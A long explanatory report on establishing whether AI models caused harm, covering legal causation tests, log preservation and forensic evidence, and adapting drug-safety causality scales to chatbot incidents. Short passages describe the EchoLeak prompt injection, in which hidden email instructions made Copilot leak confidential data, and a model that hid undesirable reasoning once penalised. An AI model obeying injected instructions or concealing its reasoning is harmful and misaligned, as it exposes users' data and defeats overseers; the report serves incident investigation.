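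The investigator lists facts that were present and that together were enough to produce the harm, then crosses out the suspected cause. If the remaining facts are no longer enough, the crossed-out fact was a cause. For the fraud, the list might contain the man's plan, the addresses, the letters from model A, the pensioners' trust in their bank and an account to receive the money. Without the letters, nobody would have paid. Model B's letters cannot replace them because they never existed, and Wright requires every fact on the list to have been present on the occasion. So model A is a cause, while model B and the search engine are not.

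NESS also handles individually tiny contributions. Wright discusses a New York case from 1904 in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek and the stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single mill's discharge was enough to do this, and removing any one of them would have changed nothing. The court held all 26 responsible. Under NESS, the investigator picks a group of discharges just large enough to produce the stench, so each discharge in the group is necessary for the group to produce it.

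The test produces an inconveniently long list of causes, which includes the man's electricity supply and the postal service. Hart and Honoré shortened the list by leaving out conditions that merely gave another person an opportunity or a reason to act. Wright rejects that exclusion because it mixes causation with blame. Wright seems to have the better argument for incident reports, since much of what a model does for a criminal is provide opportunities.

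More strangely, the NESS test can count a model's refusal to help as a cause of harm. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates the test into equations and applies it to a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if he does not. If the trainee fires, his shot correctly counts as a cause of the death despite the backup. If he loses his nerve, his failure to fire leads the supervisor to shoot and kill the victim. The test counts each link in a chain of causes as a cause of the final result, so the failure to fire is also a cause of the death. By the same logic, if model A had refused to write the letters and the man had turned to model B, model A's refusal would be a cause of the losses.

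Beckers calls this kind of result unacceptable and adds a requirement about the route to the harm. Something counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have led to the same harm by the same route, or by part of that route. Under this requirement, model A is a cause when it writes the letters but not when it refuses. An investigator can probably do without the formal definition, as long as nobody records a refusal as a contribution to the harm.

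Sufficiency is also a demanding standard when people are involved. No law of nature guarantees that a pensioner will believe a letter in the way that physical laws guarantee that a fire with enough fuel and oxygen will burn a house. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, find ambiguities in what Wright means by both "necessary" and "sufficient". An incident report probably only needs to list facts that explain the harm without a gap.

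### Substantial factor and material contribution

Judges who find but-for too strict often turn to a looser phrase. In the United States, that phrase was long "substantial factor", which the American Law Institute adopted in its first two Restatements, influential summaries of the law. In Britain, it is "material contribution". West's *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* treats material contribution as an exception to but-for and traces it to *Wardlaw v Bonnington Castings*. There, a steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He had to prove only that the dust from that source had made a material contribution to his illness, not that he would have stayed healthy without it.

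The phrase suits harm that builds up from several sources. It also leads to a sensible answer in the fraud case, because the letters were the means of deception and so were not trivial, and Model B's existence does not make them less important.

But the test contains no method for reaching that answer. Wright and Puppe call such phrases "merely labels" for a conclusion the court has not explained, and complain that words like "substantial" bring judgments about responsibility into a question of fact. In the creek case, for example, the court described each mill's discharge as "merely nominal", almost the opposite of material, and still held every mill owner responsible. The third Restatement abandoned the old vocabulary in 2010 and now separates "factual causation" from "scope of liability".

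California's SB 53 still uses "materially contribute", and some case law there favors developers. In *Kumaraperu v. Feldsted* (2015), a California appeal court held that an event that enables harm is not necessarily a substantial factor in causing it, in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. A developer whose model only made a crime easier will probably cite that passage, but a regulator need not treat it as decisive, because it comes from a civil liability case with different wording. Anyone who applies "materially contribute" should state what made the contribution more than trivial, for example that the output helped the user complete a step he could not do alone or avoid a safeguard.

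### Halpern and Pearl's actual causation

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a formal definition of actual causation, meaning the cause of one particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it. The investigator describes the case with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. The investigator may then freeze some of the variables at the values they actually had. The suspected cause was a cause if changing it would change the outcome while those variables stay frozen. The ordinary but-for test is the special case in which nothing is frozen.

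For the fraud, let A be 1 if model A writes the letters, B be 1 if model B writes them, and L be 1 if the pensioners lose their money. The man uses model B if and only if model A does not write the letters, so B = 1 − A. The pensioners lose their money if either A or B is 1. In the actual case, A = 1, B = 0 and L = 1.

Setting A to 0 makes B equal to 1, and the loss still occurs, so model A is not a cause under the but-for test. If B is instead held at its actual value of 0, setting A to 0 results in no letters and no loss, so model A is a cause under this second test.

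The result depends on the choice of variables, as Halpern shows with a railway switch. An engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. Throwing the switch is not a cause of the arrival if a single variable represents which track the train takes, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. Similarly, an investigator will clear model A if a single variable represents "which tool the man used", but not if each model has its own variable.

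Halpern also discusses an extension that excludes imagined situations less normal than the real one. A provider's expert could argue that a determined fraudster who lost access to model A would not normally ignore model B, which would clear model A again. Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition "right", and researchers are still revising this one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a 2025 extension to systems that involve chance. The method is most useful when an investigator has detailed logs and can write a realistic equation for each filter, tool and model in a system, but for a conversation between a chatbot and a person, the equations would mostly be guesses.

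| Test | Is model A a cause of the losses? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | No, because model B was available | Clears anything with a good substitute |
| But-for, with the harm "in its concrete form" | Yes | Almost any detail can become a cause |
| NESS | Yes | Finds very many causes, and can include a refusal |
| Substantial factor or material contribution | Probably | No method for deciding what is substantial or material |
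| Halpern and Pearl, modified | Yes, if each model has its own variable | Depends on the choice of variables |

### The probability of necessity

All these tests require the investigator to know what each person would have done, or at least how the events were connected. Often the investigator has only rates, as with the burst appendixes, and can then give at most a probability.

The probability of necessity is the probability that a harm which followed an exposure would not have occurred without the exposure. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to estimate it from the relative risk (RR), the probability of the harm with the exposure divided by its probability without the exposure.

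To see where their formula comes from, divide a population into four groups:

- people who come to harm whether or not they are exposed (a share *d* of the population)
- people who come to harm only if exposed (a share *h*)
- people who come to harm only if not exposed, because the exposure protects them (a share *s*)
- people who stay safe either way

Let *d* be the share of people who would come to harm with or without exposure, *h* the share who would come to harm only if exposed, and *s* the share who would come to harm only if not exposed. The risk of harm is then *d* + *h* with exposure and *d* + *s* without it. Among people who were exposed and came to harm, the share who would have been safe without exposure is *h* / (*d* + *h*), which is called the probability of necessity.

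Two assumptions make it possible to calculate this from the two risks. There must be no confounding, which here means that exposed people would have had the same risk as unexposed people if nobody had exposed them. And the exposure must never prevent the harm, so that *s* is zero. Then *d* is simply the risk without exposure, *h* is the difference between the two risks, and

probability of necessity = (risk with exposure − risk without) / risk with exposure = 1 − 1/RR.

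For the appendixes, the relative risk is 230/200, or 1.15, and the formula gives 13%, as did the earlier count of thirty extra cases.

The second assumption is doubtful for a chatbot. The product that wrongly reassures one user may prompt another to go to hospital in time. Suppose it prevented 50 burst appendices that year. Then only 150 of the 200 cases expected without it still occurred, and it caused the other 80 of the 230 actual cases. The probability of necessity is 80/230, or about 35%, although the relative risk is still 1.15.

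Tian and Pearl prove that without the second assumption, 1 − 1/RR is a lower bound. The upper bound is either 1 or the probability of staying safe without exposure divided by the risk with exposure, whichever is smaller. For a rare harm, the upper bound is nearly always 1. The rates alone therefore place the probability for an appendix patient between 13% and 100%, and reporting only "13%" would overstate how precisely it is known. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range.

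Confounding can cause larger errors. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, which gives a probability of necessity of 12.5% on the simple formula. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Together, the two sets of figures show that the drug caused every death among the people who chose to take it, although each set alone seems to favour the manufacturer.

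The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 in 1,000 patients would die, or 28 of the 2,000 who chose whether to take it. Among those 2,000, 28 non-users died, which accounts for all of the expected deaths. So none of the users would have died without the drug, and the drug killed the two who died. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers to produce this result, and the calculation ignores sampling error. The method is still relevant to AI providers, who may have both randomised tests of different model versions and records of how people use the product by choice, so a regulator should ask for both.

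### Why a doubled risk became a legal threshold

At a relative risk of 2, the probability that the exposure was necessary for a given case is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. Anything above 2 makes it more likely than not, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil court. An American judge reasoned this way in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disease that followed swine flu vaccination. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes the passage. Some national insurance schemes also use a doubled risk to decide whether a cancer is work-related, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*.

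The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in 1988 that the calculation relies on relative risk, which measures only excess cases, the extra harms that occurred by the end of a study. It leaves out harms that the exposure helped to cause but that would have occurred by then anyway, perhaps later than they did or through another biological process. In their words, quoted by Schachtman Law's *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk*, "all excess cases are etiologic cases, but not vice versa". An etiologic case is one that the exposure helped to bring about.

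*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people, each of whom has an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies early in the study, and his twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survive. Half of each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero. Yet the exposure brought forward the only death in the exposed group. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts generally count a harm that would otherwise have happened later. A court should therefore count this death.

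The same could happen with a chatbot that persuades a heart patient to stop taking his tablets. If he would have had a heart attack within five years anyway, a five-year study will show no excess heart attacks, even if the bad advice brought his attack forward by four years.

*Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) describes equating the excess share with the probability of causation as one of the most common errors among expert witnesses, and one that has entered precedents and legislation. A relative risk above 2 can still support a finding that causation is more likely than not, if there is no confounding and the person is typical of those in the study. It is a mistake to treat a figure below 2 as ruling out that finding. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer,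 explains that such a figure on its own does not show whether causation is more likely than not. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* also argues that the law should not require a doubled risk.

Schachtman Law, a defence-minded legal blog, replies that the objection is too sweeping to help claimants who rely on increased risk. That is a fair point in a lawsuit, because showing that the exposure caused an unknown number of other cases does not show that it caused the claimant's. The point has less force when a company is deciding whether to report a suspicion to a regulator. A provider that finds a relative risk of 1.6 should not write "causation unlikely" in its report.

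### How courts make proof easier

Sometimes nobody can prove causation, even after a careful investigation. Wright and Puppe describe the courts' responses as second-best justice. One response is proportional liability, in which a defendant pays a share of the damages equal to the statistical probability that it caused the harm. Under the simple formula, the chatbot's provider would pay each appendix patient 13% of the loss.

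Courts can use market-share liability when a plaintiff cannot identify which company caused the harm. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could not discover which company had made the tablets. New York's highest court made the manufacturers pay according to their shares of the market. A company could not avoid liability even by proving that a particular woman's mother had taken another company's tablets, because such exceptions would have undermined the scheme. A court could treat AI providers the same way if a fraudster's letters survived but nobody could tell which model had written them. The method is nearly useless for an incident report, since a regulator needs to know which model needs fixing.

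The EU's new Product Liability Directive relies on presumptions. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. There are two ways around the last step:

- If she proves the defect, and her damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes the causal link.
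- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, she need only show that the link is likely. The court can presume the defect on the same basis.

The defendant may rebut either presumption. The woman who had a stroke after stopping her blood-thinning tablets would have a good case on causation, because a stroke is what doctors expect when a patient at risk stops taking them. She would first have to persuade the court that a wrong answer made the chatbot defective, which is not settled. The provider could respond by citing the message in which she complained to her sister about the tablets. The pensioners would get nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

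These rules determine who pays when the facts are unclear, but they do not establish what happened. If an investigator uses a presumption because the logs are missing, the report should state this so that later readers do not mistake the presumption for a finding.

### Matching the test to the report

NESS is the best working test for a report under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires an account of the chain of events from the model's involvement to the harm, and a NESS list already comes close to one. Model B and the search engine belong in the same report, but in a separate sentence. Wright and Puppe treat the fact that a victim would have been harmed anyway as a limit on liability, distinct from causation, and a report can make the same distinction.

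Providers of high-risk systems have to start with the but-for test because the Commission's draft guidance uses it. They should describe the harm as the AI Act does, as a death or a serious injury, and not keep adding details to get a different answer. If the but-for test fails only because a substitute for the model was available, not reporting would be risky, since courts tend to treat a fire that destroys a house as a cause even if a second fire would have destroyed it later. The same caution applies to "results in" and "causing" in the American state laws. For "materially contribute", an investigator can use NESS to establish a contribution and then explain why it was more than trivial.

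The but-for test is more useful once the regulator considers remedies. If every other route had stayed open, making model A refuse such letters would not have saved any of the forty pensioners. A regulator should know that before ordering the change. For a pattern like the appendixes, the report should give the range for the probability of necessity and the assumptions behind it, and leave the individual cases undecided.

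## Collecting evidence of what the model did

Every causal test depends on facts about what the model produced, who saw it and what that person did next. Several companies and people hold the records, and some records last only a few weeks. An investigator must first identify the model involved, because that determines whom to ask for everything else.

### Identifying the model and its version

Chatbots usually display a product name, which may not identify the underlying model. An insurer, for example, may change model suppliers without renaming its chatbot. The chatbot's own answer about which model it uses is weak evidence because it may repeat a name from its instructions or training data. The insurer's bills are better evidence, and its technical log is better still because a request to a model normally includes the version. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, people who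 report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the right logs.

The version matters because providers change models without changing their names. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, so people who took bad advice from it on 20 April and 26 April may have used quite different products. The system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, can matter as much as the model. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa when users had asked about something else.

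*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that a report give the exact versions of the model and the system around it, as well as settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

One product may contain several models, for example one that writes answers and another that checks them. If a dangerous answer got past the checking model, the investigator needs both models' logs. In the reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter answers the same block of questions for each system and marks each system as the main contributor or another contributor.

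### Preserving the records

Conversation logs are the most urgent evidence to collect because the provider may soon delete them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. If a relative complains in the sixth week, the provider may already have deleted its copy. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for a set period and extending that period when an investigation may follow. It suggests longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as when a model can spend a user's money.

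Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. This rule does not require them to keep ordinary conversations in case one later turns out to be relevant to an incident.

High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized companies often cannot prove that their retention policy covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

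An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the six-month minimum for keeping logs usually will not apply to it. The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in May 2026, also delayed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

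Preserving evidence also means not changing the system too soon. A company that discovers a dangerous answer will want to correct it quickly, but the correction may destroy the only version of the system that reproduces the fault. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider may make the change once it has informed them.

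The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets this rule broadly. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, edited log files, overwritten training data and disabled monitoring tools. The Act mentions only investigations that alter the system, so applying the rule to a routine update goes somewhat beyond the text. The Code's commitment on incidents contains no such rule for model providers, but they would still be wise to save the model, its instructions and its filters before changing anything, and to record the time of the change.

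An investigator who copies files should also be able to show that nobody has edited the copies. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, did this with hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the code is the same in court as on the day of collection, the file is almost certainly unchanged, though the hash cannot show whether the file was complete when it was collected.

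### What each kind of record can show

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Provider, deployer or both; sometimes the user | The exact words typed and generated, with times | Whether the user believed the answer or knew it already |
| Account data | Provider and payment company | Which account made the request, who paid and where the login came from | Who was at the keyboard |
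| Agent activity log | Whoever runs the agent; owners of the tools it used | The pages, commands, purchases and errors, in order | The model's real reason for an action |
| Seized device | Police or the owner | Local chats, model files, browsing history and messages | Encrypted or overwritten material; use of another device |
| Traces in malicious code | Victims and security companies | An address or access key that leads to a provider's account | Reliably, whether a model wrote the code |
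| Provenance mark | Anyone with the file, though reading the mark may need the provider's detector | That a certain company's model probably generated the file | Who requested it, and for what |

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a bank account. Its log may include a reasoning trace, the text the model generates while working towards an answer. The trace can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cautions that it does not always match the process that produced the action. The paper also cites an experiment in which penalising a model for undesirable reasoning led it to hide the behaviour. A trace with no sign of a problem is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

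Some malicious programs call a model while they run. These programs have to contain the address of a service and usually an access key, which the provider can match to an account, though the account may be stolen. Tidy formatting and long comments in the code are much weaker evidence, because so many programmers now use models for ordinary work. A developer's threat report can sometimes add information about the account involved.

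Provenance marks, such as watermarks, are hidden signals in a file that identify its source. NVIDIA states that its models embed watermarks as they generate output, so that others can trace it. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that only NVIDIA's and Microsoft's explicitly mentioned downstream attribution, which means tracing outputs or problems once other people are using a model. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a model did not produce a file, since the model may never have added one or editing may have removed it.

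### When the logs are split, missing or private

If the model is built into another company's product, an investigator can match the provider's records to the deployer's using a request number or the exact time of the request. The investigator should also ask for everything the deployer's software added to the customer's question, including hidden instructions and documents. For example, if an insurer's app had inserted an out-of-date leaflet about medicines, the model may only have repeated it.

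If a person used several models, the investigator has to match each model's outputs to the material that person finally used. Suppose the man who defrauded the Danish pensioners had used both model A and model B. If model A's log contains an invented bank department that also appears in 31 of the forty letters, that detail links those 31 to model A, even if he rewrote everything else in them. The other nine could have come from model B or an old template, or he could have written them himself. Unless model B's provider has a matching log, the source of those nine is unknown, and it would be a mistake to attribute all forty to model A because its records are better.

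When a model runs on a private computer, the provider has no record of what it did, but the computer itself may hold a lot of evidence. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three popular programs for running models at home, on Windows and Linux, and recovered readable prompt histories and detailed records of model use. Ollama normally keeps its models and logs in a known folder, but llama.cpp has no standard location, so an investigator may have to search the whole disk.

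Murtuza assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk or shredded files, but a careful criminal may well have done so. A model file on the disk shows only that someone had the model. A usage log with times is much better evidence that someone ran it. If the file's hash matches the one the developer published, the investigator has identified the exact model, but a modified version will not match and may lack the original's safeguards.

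Deleting a chat does not always remove it from the device. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues acted out criminal uses of the ChatGPT app on one Windows computer and captured its disk and memory before and after deleting the chats. They could still recover chat history and traces of use. But they tested a single machine and knew what to look for, so their result is weak evidence of what could be recovered from a phone that someone has used for another two months. Network monitoring cannot replace lost chats, because it captures only traffic sent after the monitoring starts.

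Privacy law can also prevent investigators from obtaining existing logs. It is simplest to ask the user, who can hand over her phone or demand a copy of her personal data from the company. If that isn't possible, the investigator may need a warrant or a formal order, and has to stay within its scope, since chat histories are full of medical and financial details unrelated to the case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes putting redacted logs in the report and keeping the full version for investigators who ask. Removing names does not fully protect privacy, because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, researchers have recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

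### Reconstructing the chain of events

Once the records are in, the investigator can work out why the system behaved as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a framework for this, borrowed from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, with three kinds of cause:

- System factors are features the product has in every use. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools.
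- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague request, a tool that failed or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The label describes behaviour and does not assume that the model thinks as a person does.

One incident can involve a missing safeguard, deception by a third party, and a mistake by the model. A shopping agent that buys from a fraudulent site may have had no filter for such sites, encountered a convincing fake, and overlooked the odd web address. Each problem needs a different remedy, and different companies may have to apply them.

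The framework also determines what evidence to request. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers. System documentation should include a record of what changed with each new version. Information about tools should include their state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket, along with any errors. In severe cases the paper wants investigators to have supervised access to the system itself, so that they can reconstruct the incident. (Replaying a scenario with changed inputs is a method of its own.)

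The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that outside researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The email is a documented contextual factor. The scaffolding's design is not public, but it is fair to infer that it failed to block both the malicious input and the harmful output. How the model handled the instructions is unknown. It may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. These faults might need different repairs, so an outsider without the logs and reasoning traces cannot tell whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

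### Linking the output to what the person did

An answer cannot have prompted a decision made before it, so the investigator needs to convert all timestamps to the same time zone. Servers often record time in UTC, while phones show local time. Suppose a server logs an answer at 19:02 UTC on a June evening, and a user's phone in Madrid shows that she sent a text at 20:30. Madrid is two hours ahead of UTC in June, so she sent the text 32 minutes before the answer, even though the unconverted times suggest she sent it afterward.

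The fact that a person acted after receiving an output is, by itself, weak evidence that the output influenced them. The evidence is much stronger if the action reproduces something peculiar to the output, such as a bank department the model invented or an unusual dose. A reply like "thanks, I'll do that" is also evidence of influence, although people sometimes say such things just to end a conversation.

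The next step is to search for other sources of help as thoroughly as for the model's output, by checking browsing history, calls, messages, notes and books, and asking friends what they said. If a fraudster spent three evenings with a bilingual friend and ten minutes with model A, only the ten minutes leave a transcript, and anyone working from it will probably overestimate the model's part. It helps to record "searched and found nothing" separately from "did not search", because a blank space in a report could mean either.

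The same bias distorts comparisons between companies. A provider that keeps its logs for two years will appear in more findings than one that deletes them after a month or publishes its weights, even if their models contribute equally to harm. A regulator who ranks providers by confirmed incidents could penalize some of them for keeping good records.

Providers also hold much of the evidence about their own conduct, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find. A company could truthfully submit two conversations where its model refused to help and omit a third where it complied. The regulator should ask for whole conversations, the search terms staff used to find them, and the number of results they left out. Selective omissions may make the model's role look smaller, but there is no reason to expect this bias to cancel out the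 other one.

### A worked timeline

The woman who stopped taking her blood-thinning tablets is an example, with some details invented here. She used a travel insurer's chatbot that ran on another company's model. Her family complained on 8 July, 34 days after the conversation. The provider had deleted its logs after 30 days, and she cannot remember the evening.

In the table, "documented" means a record shows the link directly, "inferred" means the evidence supports the link but another explanation is possible, and "unknown" means the evidence does not show whether the link exists. All times are local.

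| When | Link in the chain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 18:40 | She complains to her sister about the tablets | Documented | Text on the sister's phone |
| 4 June, 21:02 | She asks whether she can stop them for two weeks, and the chatbot answers yes | Documented | Insurer's log and her phone |
| 4 June, 21:02 | A particular version of the model wrote the answer | Inferred | Insurer's settings for that week; the provider's log has gone |
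| 4 June, 21:02 | The insurer's instruction to keep replies short removed a warning | Unknown | The instruction is in the log, but its effect is not |
| 4 June, 21:03 | She reads the answer | Inferred | She typed "great, thanks" |
| 4 June, 21:15 | She gets advice from someone else | Unknown | A 22-minute call to her sister, who cannot recall whether they discussed the tablets; no relevant web searches |
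| 5 June | She stops taking the tablets | Inferred | A packet at home holds every tablet from that day on, but she could have had another |
| 5 June | The answer contributed to her decision | Inferred | The timing and her reply support it; the text of 3 June counts against it |
| 14 June | She has a stroke | Documented | Hospital record |
| 14 June | Missing the tablets contributed to the stroke | Inferred | A neurologist found the kind of clot the tablets help to prevent |

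The documented rows show that the model was involved. Finding that it contributed to the stroke depends on four inferences: that she read the answer, acted on it, actually stopped the tablets, and would have been less likely to have the stroke if she had kept taking them. None of these is far-fetched, but writing "the chatbot told her to stop, and she had a stroke" would hide all four.

The provider needs the missing version number to find the fault and check whether other customers received the same advice, though the number has little bearing on whether the answer influenced her. A request for the logs on 20 June would probably have arrived in time.

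The table can go under "chain of events" in the Commission's form for model providers, published on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). If the sister later remembers telling her to call a pharmacist, or saying that a fortnight would do no harm, the investigator can change the 21:15 row in the next update and reconsider the row about her decision.

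## Judging a case in which a user harmed themselves or someone else

Several links in the stroke timeline are marked "inferred", and a regulator will want to know how strong they are taken together. Drug-safety specialists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they must use terms such as "possible" to grade whether a drug made a patient ill, even when no laboratory test can show whether it did. Their grading tools are a useful starting point for cases of self-harm and violence, in which any effect of the model comes through the actions of a person with their own history and reasons.

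### How drug safety grades a single case

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme, publishes the WHO-UMC system. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories. The right-hand column below adapts each category to a chatbot and is not part of the original.

| Category | What a drug case must show | A version for a chatbot |
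|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; the event is a recognised, specific reaction; it eased on withdrawal and, if necessary, returned on re-exposure | Almost never available |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; a reasonable response to withdrawal | The output came first, the person took up something specific to it, and a proper search found no better explanation |
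| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event | The output came first and bears on the act, but illness, other people or other sources could also explain it |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and plausible explanations elsewhere | The person had already decided, or the output had nothing to do with the act |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | The investigator is waiting for logs |
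| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can add to | The logs are gone and there is no witness |

Assessors grade most drug cases as "possible" or "probable", so they usually start with one of those and check whether the next category up or down fits better. The centre warns that such grading cannot prove that a drug caused an event or measure how much it contributed.

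In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced a more mechanical method, a scale on which the assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. An answer of "do not know" always scores zero. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from drugs, reproduces the scale with its instructions.

| Question | Yes | No | Does it carry over to a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
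| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Partly; reports exist, but few are conclusive |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | Sometimes, but never after a death |
| 4. Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | Only if the person went back by choice |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, and it is the hardest question |
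| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | With care |
| 9. Did the patient react this way before to a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | Yes, for another chatbot |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, but it confirms only that the event happened |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

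Nobody should apply these points to a chatbot as they stand. Suppose a man used a chatbot for recipes and died by suicide a month later. The death followed the use (+2) and a coroner confirmed it (+1), so the case scores 3 and counts as "possible" before anyone has read the conversations. A long history of severe depression would take off only one point. A death can also hardly ever score more than 8, because the questions about stopping, restarting, placebos and blood levels add no points. The questions are still worth asking, but the answers should not be added up into a score.

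Trained assessors also often disagree. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), pairs of experienced raters graded 48 hospital cases. Using WHO-UMC, the two raters chose the same category in 34 cases, a kappa of 0.61. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Using a newer flowchart from Liverpool, which should have been more consistent because it is more explicit, they matched in 22 cases, a kappa of 0.27. The flowchart's developers had seven people score 40 cases on the Naranjo scale and found a kappa of 0.45 (*Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*). LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using Naranjo agreed on only 45%. The verdict also varies with the algorithm,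 as Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) noted in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* before having four judges apply ten algorithms to 44 hospital cases.

Mouton and colleagues also noticed that, whichever tool they used, one rater leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely". This should worry a regulator, especially since a provider's employee, unlike those raters, has a stake in the answer.

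AI incidents are probably no easier to grade. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, their two coders reached an agreement score of 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had failed. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, and the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

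### Timing, other causes, dose and withdrawal

An assessor can estimate from pharmacology roughly how soon a drug reaction can appear, but conversations have no such window, since a sentence may affect someone months after they read it. The investigator can at least establish the order of events, and it helps to date separately when an idea first appeared, when it grew worse, and when the person acted. If a woman wrote about suicide in her diary before she opened an account, the chatbot did not give her the idea, but it may still have contributed to the idea growing worse or to her acting on it.

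The Naranjo instructions include a rule relevant to nearly every lawsuit in this area: "A risk or susceptibility factor is not an alternative cause." Depression is an alternative cause if it would probably have led to the same act at about the same time. If it made the person easier for a chatbot to sway, it is a susceptibility factor and doesn't weaken the case against the chatbot. Reclassifying an illness from one to the other changes the Naranjo score by three points. Often an illness is both, in proportions nobody can work out, and whoever writes the report should say so.

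Dose means hours or messages per day. A rise in dose before a crisis may mean that the chatbot made the person feel worse, or that the person talked to it more because they already felt worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomised the chatbot's style and the topic of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so the trial cannot show whether the heavier use came before the loneliness and dependence or after.

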